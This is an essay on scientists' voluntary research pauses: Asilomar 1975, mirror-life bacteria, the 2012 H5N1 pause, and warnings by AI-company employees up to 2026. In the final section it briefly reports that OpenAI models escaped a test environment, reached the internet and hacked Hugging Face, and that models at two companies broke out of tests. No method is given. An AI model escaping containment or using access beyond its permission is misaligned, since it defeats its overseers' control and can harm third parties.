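The organisers' central principle was that containment should match the estimated risk. They admitted that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they wanted to start with strict standards and revise them as evidence came in. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) set out four levels of risk and listed experiments that nobody should do yet.

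| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates fine droplets |
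| Moderate | DNA from animal viruses and warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs from drifting out, weakened bacteria and carriers |
| High | Work that could create a severe danger to people or the environment | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous germs; toxin genes; cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products | None sufficient at the time |

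Participants received the draft, of about 2,500 words, at 8:30 on the last morning and had to finish by noon. Berg hoped to avoid formal votes, but Brenner asked for one on the proposition that work should continue with safeguards and that "the pause is over". An overwhelming majority agreed. People then proposed amendments faster than others could write them down. When they asked for more discussion, the organisers reminded them of the time. Lederberg complained that the group was being "railroaded".

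Shortly before noon Berg called for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Lederberg and Watson. Support was less solid than the vote suggests. Anderson, who thought the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad", voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues and did not want to be completely negative. After the vote, the organisers also redrafted the statement before it went to the Academy.

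### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

The day after the conference, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. In July 1976 the NIH issued full guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the two scales they combined. The physical scale ran from P1, ordinary good practice, through P3, a laboratory under negative air pressure, to P4, with the air locks and showers used for the deadliest germs. The biological scale ran from EK1, the standard K-12 laboratory strain of E. coli, to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required feeding tests on animals to confirm this.

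The NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA research and could enforce the guidelines by withholding grants. It had no such power over private companies.

Evidence that the standard strain, K-12, was safer than people had feared was already available in 1975, when Anderson and a British colleague presented experiments at Asilomar suggesting that it was unlikely to pass plasmids to other bacteria in the gut. Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth dismissed the danger that K-12 would become an epidemic germ. Biologists also discovered introns, stretches of DNA inside the genes of higher organisms that their cells edit out before making a protein. Bacteria cannot do this editing, so most natural animal genes would not work in them.

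The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, and by 2015 they put few constraints on recombinant DNA research. The new evidence was reason enough for the change, and the Asilomar statement had called for revising the rules in either direction as scientists learned more. Yi argues that commercial ambition also contributed, which may be true.

### Kennedy, Congress and Cambridge

The scientists at Asilomar had hoped to keep control of the issue, but it soon became political. Fredrickson remembered the first press commentary, written by reporters who had attended, as generally respectful, while Time magazine described a burst of frightening headlines. In April 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy began hearings on the new genetics.

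Kennedy objected that the scientists had been making public policy, and making it alone. He had a good case, because the public paid for the work and would share the danger, and by Dworkin's estimate the scientists at Asilomar outnumbered the policy experts by about 35 to one. In the scientists' defence, their statement had no legal force, and elected officials could still overrule them. Kennedy himself praised the NIH in July 1976 for consulting people outside science before it issued the guidelines. He and Senator Jacob Javits then asked President Ford to extend the guidelines to private companies and other federal agencies.

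Kennedy later sponsored a bill for a national commission like the one that regulated atomic energy. The bill died in a House committee, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). Some scientists who had called for the moratorium worked hard against legislation. Cohen opposed federal controls. Zinder lobbied against a restrictive bill that the New York legislature had passed, and Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it in 1977. Critics could reasonably ask why scientists who had publicised the danger now didn't want anyone else to regulate it. The scientists could answer that the evidence of danger was weakening. Lederberg also raised a practical objection, writing to Kennedy in April 1977 that if every town reopened the debate, researchers would never know which rules to follow.

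The best-known local dispute took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. Mayor Alfred Vellucci persuaded the city council in July 1976 to ban work at the P3 level, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a hostile account that treats him as a demagogue. The council handed the question to a board of citizens, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. After about six months the board recommended adopting the NIH guidelines as a city ordinance, and the council did so. (The National Library of Medicine is therefore mistaken in writing that none of the federal, state or local proposals of the 1970s became law.)

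The Cambridge board is the best evidence against the fear that ordinary people would panic and stop the research. Its members studied the question and accepted much the same safeguards as the experts had, but gave them the force of law. The comparison with the experts is limited because the board had months rather than days and could start from rules scientists had already written. New York's legislators, who also answered to the public, wanted tighter restrictions.

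### What the agenda left out

Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge board, criticised Asilomar in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) for its choice of participants, its unclear way of reaching decisions, its narrow scope and its handling of dissent. He thought the organisers could have asked health organisations to nominate infectious-disease experts and invited environmental and workplace-safety groups, though he admitted that the organisers might then have lost control of the issues.

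In *Molecular Politics* (1994), the historian Susan Wright made a related argument, that scientists kept the decisions in the hands of laboratory experts by treating the problem as one of laboratory hazards. Yi reports Wright's analysis of the objections to the draft NIH guidelines at a public hearing. Only one group objected because of the hazards themselves, as they thought scientists knew too little to let the experiments multiply. A second group worried about research without government money, which the guidelines would not cover, and a third wanted more public representation.

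GMWatch, a group critical of genetic engineering, quotes the historian Charles Weiner as saying that the conference concentrated "on the means, not the ends". That is accurate, and Baltimore had said as much in his opening speech. Whether this was a mistake depends partly on what the conference could have achieved in three and a half days. By keeping to containment, the organisers produced rules that laboratories could use immediately. They were unlikely to settle the ethics of altering human beings, an alteration that was not yet possible.

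Excluding military uses is easier to defend in principle, because governments were already dealing with biological weapons by treaty. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, note that the Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. But the treaty had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which sent five scientists to Asilomar, secretly violated it on a large scale.

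The exclusion of experts on disease is harder to justify, because it weakened the conference at the task its organisers had chosen. Anderson and Krimsky, who disagreed about a great deal, both complained of it. The organisers partly conceded the point in their final statement, writing that molecular biologists did not generally study how bacteria survive in nature and would need help from people who did.

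### The Stanford patent

While the moratorium was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method of cloning genes. Niels Reimers, who managed the university's inventions, had read about Morrow's frog experiment in *The New York Times* in May 1974. Berg told Reimers he had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated too, but Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave all the profit from their research to industry. Cohen submitted a formal description of the invention on 24 June, a month before *Science* printed the call for a moratorium with his name and Boyer's on it. Stanford filed the application in November, just before the legal deadline.

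By the time of Asilomar, quite a few people knew that Stanford was seeking a patent. Reimers had written to the NIH's patent manager in August 1974. Stanford's lawyer had asked Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, to sign away any claim to be inventors, and both refused. Morrow wrote to Berg about it on 23 January 1975. In early February, Stanford officials discussed with some of the university's biochemists how it would look to seek a patent while urging other scientists to go slowly. They considered giving up the patent. Cohen said he would not gain personally, and Stanford's lawyer told the biochemists that Boyer would not either.

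Berg did not tell the conference about the patent application. Yi cites the historian Matthew Cobb's view that Berg feared the news would derail the discussion of safety. Rumours circulated anyway. Helling asked Cohen about the application at the meeting, and Cohen refused to discuss it. But most participants seem not to have known that two signers of the moratorium were seeking a patent on the technique the conference had met to regulate.

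Boyer, who had been thinking since 1974 about using bacteria to make human insulin, founded Genentech with the investor Robert Swanson in April 1976. That June, scientists at a symposium at MIT challenged Cohen about the patent, and he answered that Stanford would require licensed companies to follow the NIH guidelines. This would have extended the rules to industry, where the NIH had no power. The argument also suited Stanford, which had wanted the patent for its income. Days later Cohen told Reimers that he would not object if the university dropped the patent.

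In the race to clone the insulin gene, a researcher at UCSF broke the guidelines in early 1977 by using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Colleagues discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for several weeks before destroying them. Boyer saw such problems delay his rivals and chose another route. Genentech paid chemists to build an artificial insulin gene, which the restrictions on natural human DNA did not cover, and announced in September 1978 that bacteria had made the hormone.

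Yi concludes that commercial interests had a growing influence on gene cloning while scientists debated safety, and that without Asilomar another laboratory might have won the race. The study shows convincingly that the search for profit overlapped with the moratorium, but not that anyone called for the moratorium in order to profit. Berg had abandoned his experiment in 1971, before there was anything to patent, and later had doubts about patenting. Cohen and Boyer had an interest in the method, but Cohen voted against the conference statement, and Genentech's founders treated the guidelines as an obstacle to avoid. Genentech benefited from finding a way around them, but nobody could have planned on that in 1974.

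It is fairer to criticize the failure to tell the conference about the application. Participants could have judged Cohen's contributions better if they had known, and Berg was in a position to tell them. His silence protected the discussion of safety but also gave later critics a reason to doubt it.

### Was the alarm mistaken?

Many people have praised the scientists' restraint. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), one of the four lawyers recalls a scientist's phrase about "self denial" in the face of intellectual temptation. Dworkin considered the procedure incredible but found it hard to believe that speaking out had left any of the organisers better off. That was a little too generous, because they gained fame, but they did delay their own research, anger colleagues and invite regulation they could have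 avoided by saying nothing.

Watson soon decided that the moratorium had been a mistake. Distillations quotes him calling it "a silly emotional response" that scientists should be ashamed of. Cohen and Boyer also criticised the process. Even Berg wrote to a senator in 1977 that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous", though he was complaining about the politics and later defended the original caution.

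Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA research of the kind that Asilomar covered. How much this proves depends on how many experiments people have done and under what conditions. If every experiment has the same small chance, p, of starting an outbreak, the chance that n experiments all pass safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 1,000 safe experiments, p could still be as high as 0.3%, since at that value there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of a clean record. That risk would still be worrying if an outbreak could kill thousands of people. After a million safe experiments, the same reasoning lowers the limit to about three in a million.

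In 1975 biologists had done few such experiments, so they could not have known from experience that the work was safe. The clean record of the first years after Asilomar is ambiguous, because strict containment might have prevented accidents. The record since the NIH relaxed the rules is much better evidence. Laboratories throughout the world have routinely cloned genes with light precautions for decades, and the epidemic of cancer from gut bacteria that Pollack feared has not appeared.

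So Watson was right that ordinary gene cloning posed very little danger, but that does not make the moratorium silly. Fredrickson argues that a fair judge should ignore both the absence of accidents and the later benefits, because nobody at Asilomar could have known of either. Given what they did know, delaying two kinds of experiments for seven months was a precaution with little downside. The years of restrictions that followed are harder to defend, especially those on work with K-12 after 1977. The clean record of routine cloning is also weak evidence about the safety of experiments that deliberately make a dangerous germ more dangerous.

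Asilomar may have had benefits even though the main fear was mistaken. According to Grace, Berg later named better laboratory safety as one of its most important results. Before the 1970s, biologists handled viruses on open benches and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that people who use insulin should be grateful for Asilomar as well as for genetic engineering. The argument is that clear rules reassured the public and let the research continue. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows what Congress would have done if the scientists had kept quiet.

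### The fiftieth anniversary

Scientists, historians and others returned to Asilomar from 23 to 26 February 2025 for a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". They produced a collection of "entreaties", or calls for discussion and action, rather than attempting a single statement like that of 1975. The subjects included the use of AI in synthetic biology and the release of engineered organisms into the environment. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that at least 10% of attendees endorsed each entreaty. With a threshold that low, the collection is better evidence of participants' concerns than of agreement among them.

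During the meeting, civil society groups and some academics also revived the old complaint about legitimacy in a statement disputing the meeting's right to propose policy. GMWatch summarized the statement in *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) as a warning that scientists must not regulate themselves. A few weeks earlier, Hurlbut had argued in *Taking responsibility* (2025), published in *Science*, that the specific rules of 1975 mattered less than the model of self-government that scientists took from them.

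## Mirror life and bird flu: two later pauses in biology

In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror-image bacteria. No such bacteria existed, but some of the scientists had hoped to build them. Almost thirteen years earlier, 39 influenza researchers had paused experiments on how the H5N1 bird flu virus spreads, after an outcry over viruses that two of their laboratories had already made. Unlike the 2024 group, which included people raising the alarm about their own field, the flu researchers stopped because other people were alarmed, and they continued to defend the work.

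### What a mirror organism would be

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that contain the same atoms but are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of all these molecules. Evolution works in small steps and could not reverse them all at once, so one could come only from a laboratory.

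With suitable food, such a bacterium would live much like an ordinary one, but other organisms might fail to defend themselves against it. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems largely recognise invaders by the shapes of their molecules. Immune cells might not detect a mirror bacterium, and they would have trouble cutting up its proteins, a step that normally helps the body make antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy body clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. Other animals and plants could have the same weakness.

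Outside the body, viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria could then spread like an invasive species with few natural enemies. They could not use some common nutrients, but the 38 authors concluded that nature contains enough nutrients without handedness to keep them alive.

All of this is inferred from how mirror molecules behave, since nobody has a mirror bacterium to study. Adamala and colleagues wrote that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but they did not predict that this would happen.

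### How the builders changed their minds

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest daring projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria became a favourite. The participants hoped to learn how life began and to use mirror bacteria to make long-lasting drugs. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute recalls that everybody thought the idea was "cool" and that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room.

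Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who started the later inquiry, was not trying to build mirror cells. He had helped invent gene drives, which can spread a genetic change through a wild population, and had then urged caution about using them. In 2019 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) began funding his research on biological risks, including mirror life. In February 2022 he described his fears to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman took the problem to ecologists and immunologists, and none of them could reassure him.

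From late 2023 a larger group tried to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity. It included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared a 2019 grant to explore the technology. She told Ornes she was "embarrassed" that she had not been the first to raise the risks. Glass felt ill when he realised that his two decades of work on synthetic cells might help someone cause a catastrophe.

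The scientists spent many months looking privately for reasons not to worry, which is good evidence that their concern was sincere. The builders could judge how hard a mirror cell would be to make, but they needed immunologists and ecologists to tell them what it might do. The 38 signatories worked through the same arguments together, so their signatures should not be counted as 38 independent judgments.

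### What the signers asked for and gave up

Adamala and colleagues recommended against permitting research aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence showed that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They asked funders to state publicly that they would not support such research. They also wanted steps to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a complete set of mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring sales of some ingredients.

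They rejected the use of weakened bacteria, the compromise that had worked at Asilomar. A weakened mirror bacterium might evolve, or escape through human error, and someone who had one could remove its safeguards fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

Several signers had a stake in the research. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, name Adamala and the biochemist Michael Kay as scientists who had once hoped to help create mirror life. According to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, some members of the group that formed around the warning dropped the research entirely.

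But there was little money to give up. The Congressional Research Service (2025) found two American grants for mirror cells, both from 2019, worth nearly $4 million together. The signers also asked for no new limits on making mirror molecules for medicine and wanted most work on ordinary synthetic cells to continue. Those exemptions protected research some of them did, but they also follow from the argument, because a drug molecule cannot reproduce.

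Some people may have gained from the warning. Some of the signers founded a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to study the risk. One of them, James Smith, leads it, and Coefficient Giving and other organisations fund it. But the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and its staff received no funding related to the research.

### The objections

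Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms at the University of Texas, argued in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones. He also thought the proposed limits were premature, and compared them to "banning the transistor" over fears of cybercrime 30 years later. Other critics point out that some sugar chains on bacteria already occur in both left-handed and right-handed forms, and that the immune system can recognise both. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than a single mirror protein does.

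Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, made the fullest objection. Since 2016 his laboratory has been trying to make a simplified mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins in cells. Zhu (2025) agreed that nobody should create organisms that endanger health or the environment. But he thought that mirror organisms were far beyond present science and that limits on basic research could deprive patients of useful drugs. His group had needed nearly four years to make one large piece of a mirror protein, and a cell has hundreds or thousands of different components.

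Zhu proposed waiting to make rules until someone assembles an ordinary self-reproducing cell from its parts, which nobody has yet done. He thinks a mirror cell would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to act. McCarty and Moorhouse think instead that most of the difficulty lies in making artificial life at all, and that the same methods could then be applied to mirror parts. If they are right, waiting for the ordinary cell would leave dangerously little time. Two of the signers wrote in Think Global Health that once the technology was feasible, it would be hard to stop a sufficiently motivated person from using it.

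The practical dispute is mostly about the mirror ribosome. Adamala would stop at the ribosome, because she thinks getting from there to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu thinks that step is much larger, and he wants the ribosome because it could produce candidate drugs much faster. He has a more direct professional interest in the answer than Adamala does, but he also knows from years of experience how hard the work is.

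### Meetings, funders and official bodies

The signers had promised to hold discussions in 2025, and meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and Washington. At the Asilomar anniversary meeting that February, some participants signed an appeal against mirror life. Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, said they would not pay for research leading to it. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

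Much remained unsettled at the Washington meeting, a National Academies workshop in September 2025. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records participants' remarks without endorsing them. One participant said significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another thought it too early to decide how to reduce the risk. Ellington, despite his doubts about the danger, suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a "red line". Participants also wanted to know how the immune system responds to mirror molecules. Scientists could study that without building a mirror organism, and the signers of the warning had suggested such research.

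International bodies mostly sided with the signers. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), published in February, found few foreseeable benefits and a plausible risk of catastrophe. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned that progress on mirror molecules could make mirror life cheaper to create, allowing more people to attempt it.

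This agreement is less independent than it looks, because the WHO document relies heavily on the *Science* article and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund had asked for the National Academies workshop. The funders' refusals and the UNESCO recommendation also lack the force of law, so a private sponsor could ignore them.

No such sponsor has appeared. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no research group is known to be trying to build a mirror organism, and that experts think it would take another 10 to 30 years. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, were still explaining the basic facts to officials that November. (Nicotra had signed the warning.)

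### The bird flu pause of 2012

Relman and another signer, Thomas Inglesby, had already taken part in a dispute about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely spreads from person to person. By early 2012 it had killed about 60% of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections since 2003, though the true death rate may be lower because doctors miss mild cases. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. The NIH had funded both groups.

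That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US government panel on which Relman sat, recommended that *Nature* and *Science* leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Inglesby and two colleagues argued that the risks of such work outweighed its benefits. A *New York Times* editorial in January said scientists should never have done the experiments.

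On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. In their letter to the two journals, they attributed the controversy to a "perceived fear" that the viruses might escape, and said that governments and organisations needed time to respond. They did not warn that their own work could do grave harm.

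The researchers argued that nature already posed the greater danger. H5N1 was circulating in birds, and some of the relevant mutations had already appeared there. They said that knowing which mutations mattered could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain early and check whether vaccines and drugs worked against it. Critics replied that surveillance of birds was too patchy and slow for this knowledge to be of much use, and that a natural virus might change in some other way.

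Participants at a WHO meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full and extending the pause. In March the American board reviewed revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June, while the pause on further experiments was still in force.

The bird flu pause ended on 23 January 2013, after just over a year. The researchers said that the work was important for public health and should resume in countries that had settled their safety rules. Researchers with American funding had to wait until the United States settled its own.

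The controversy had a lasting effect on American policy. In March 2012 the government ordered its agencies to review research on 15 dangerous germs and toxins for possible misuse, and in February 2013 it began requiring a special review before funding H5N1 experiments of this kind. After several accidents at federal laboratories, it paused new funding in October 2014 for research that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review process. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension while officials rewrote the policy.

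Experts still disagreed about the size of the risk. In 2014 Inglesby and the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier calculated that his laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. These estimates differ by a factor of more than a million, largely because Fouchier judged his laboratory's precautions to be much more effective. He knew those precautions better than his critics did, but he also had a stronger motive to trust them.

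### Whether an early warning is easier to give

The two cases suggest that warning is easier when the work is far from finished. The mirror-life signers could give up a distant goal and keep most of their research. Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their experiments and had papers awaiting publication and grants to defend. Accepting the critics' case would have meant admitting that they had already put the public at risk.

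But what a scientist would have to stop doing now probably matters more than the number of years left. Zhu is as far from making a mirror organism as Adamala is, and he opposes limits that would affect his current project. The biologists who called for the 1974 moratorium, by contrast, gave up experiments they could already do. The flu researchers also had a reason to continue that the mirror-life researchers lacked, because H5N1 already existed and might have become a pandemic virus on its own.

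Someone who warns early gives up less by doing so, so the warning is weaker evidence of how strongly they believe it. Early warnings are also easy to ignore. McCarty and Moorhouse describe a 1992 letter in which two Purdue University chemists, James Brewster and Michael Laskowski, responded to the making of a mirror-image protein. They warned that escaped mirror life would be immune to attack by normal life, and said that anyone hoping to make it should think this through before starting. Twenty-seven years later, the scientists in Virginia recommended funding the first steps.

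## Warnings from employees of AI companies

Since 2023, people who work for AI companies or have recently left them have warned the public that AI could do grave harm. Unlike the mirror-life scientists, who warned about an organism that nobody had made, they were warning about products their companies already sold and kept improving. In July 2026 more than a thousand of them asked the US government to help develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic, and his warning reached a much larger audience.

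### Hinton and the "right to warn"

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel Prize in physics, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He had believed that general AI was decades away, but had changed his mind. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives Hinton's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 10% to 20%. Hinton said Google had acted very responsibly. He was 75 and already famous, so he gave up little by leaving.

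Younger employees risked more by speaking out. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen withheld their names. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had little duty to tell anyone. Broad confidentiality agreements kept employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Whistleblower laws were little help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks involved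 no illegal act.

The thirteen asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

California's SB 53 has met some of these demands since January 2026. Frontier AI companies may no longer use contracts to stop safety staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, and the largest must give those staff an anonymous way to report them internally. The law does not protect an employee who goes straight to the public. For Coxon, the change in OpenAI's terms probably mattered more. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he still held OpenAI shares when he publicly called the company irresponsible, and under the old terms he might have lost them.

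Jan Leike, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and publicly warned that "the world is in peril".

### The statement of July 2026

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026. About a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The statement had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Its website later listed 1,171, and by September there were more than 1,300 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

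Many signers were very senior. They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Dario Amodei and other co-founders of Anthropic. Of the twenty people listed first on the website, eight work at Anthropic, four at OpenAI or its foundation, four at Google, three at Meta and one at a smaller company, Thinking Machines.

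The website lists all the signatories as employees, though some of them run and partly own their companies. An engineer at Anthropic risked almost nothing by signing, because Amodei had signed too. By contrast, six of the thirteen people behind the 2024 letter had felt they had to stay anonymous.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building better ones. Capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results, so society might need to buy time. But the signers argued that competition would keep any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone together.

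They therefore asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They gave no examples of these tools. At a minimum, rivals who wanted to slow down together would have to agree on what counts as slowing down, and each would need a way to check that the others had done it.

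The signers did not ask anyone to pause or slow AI now, so ABC7's headline, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, was wrong. They proposed no limit on capabilities, no law and no event that should trigger a slowdown, and they made no commitments on behalf of their companies. John Schulman, a signer who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, commented that he would like companies to start designing mechanisms for a slowdown voluntarily, before the government got involved.

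People with very different fears could sign a request this modest. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google compared AI to electricity and wanted society to be intentional about introducing AI. The number of signatures is good evidence that many insiders wanted the option of slowing down, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many expected a catastrophe.

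### How companies and the government responded

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. In a CNN report carried by ABC7 (2026), OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for such tools, "including the ability to slow it". Meta declined to comment, and Google had not replied when CNN published.

The endorsements did not require the two companies to change their plans. Both paused some of their work that summer to investigate incidents in which their models had broken out of tests. But Nolan reports that on 28 August, a month after the statement, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. This was consistent with the statement, since the signers had asked only for the means to slow down later.

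The Trump administration showed little interest in slowing AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that officials resisted efforts to restrain the technology and won the support of all G20 members for guidelines that favoured light regulation. In early September President Trump deflected questions about safety and said that "whoever wins with AI wins". The signers had hoped his government would support an international effort to make the race less urgent.

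### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He used "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people, and he expected it would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power.

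He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he said, understood the stakes but were locked in a race because they believed that no one else would act responsibly and so they had to get there first. He thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

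Coxon also wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends, and that many executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces this post, showing about 24 million views, a seventh of the first post's count. The post was arguably the more important of the two because it reported something outsiders could not easily see.

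*I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), quotes Coxon as writing that the solution might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". This went well beyond the July statement, which had not asked for any halt. Coxon also urged other researchers to consider calling for "different conditions" rather than quietly continuing their work because AI was happening anyway. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that such posts leave the public "unsure what to do next", which is fair, since few readers work at an AI company or can impose a ban on one.

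The first post had 169 million views within five days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's resignation and about 1 million for Sharma's. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, though paddo notes that Sanders was already drafting it.

Lichtenberg suggests the timing was right, because Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He also cites the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people repeat it, whatever the evidence. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his warning.

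### The colleagues who stayed

Unlike earlier resignations, Coxon's drew public support from people still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there (research on making AI systems reliably do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

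Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior". His colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic's chief executive later said he also agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

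Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan is stronger evidence than his estimate of the risk. He leads the relevant research, so he is well placed to know. The admission could also embarrass his employer, which markets itself as more careful than its competitors and was about to go public.

Hubinger confirmed what Coxon had written about the beliefs of people at Anthropic, but he also said the company was trying its best, so he did not seem to agree with Coxon that it was acting irresponsibly.

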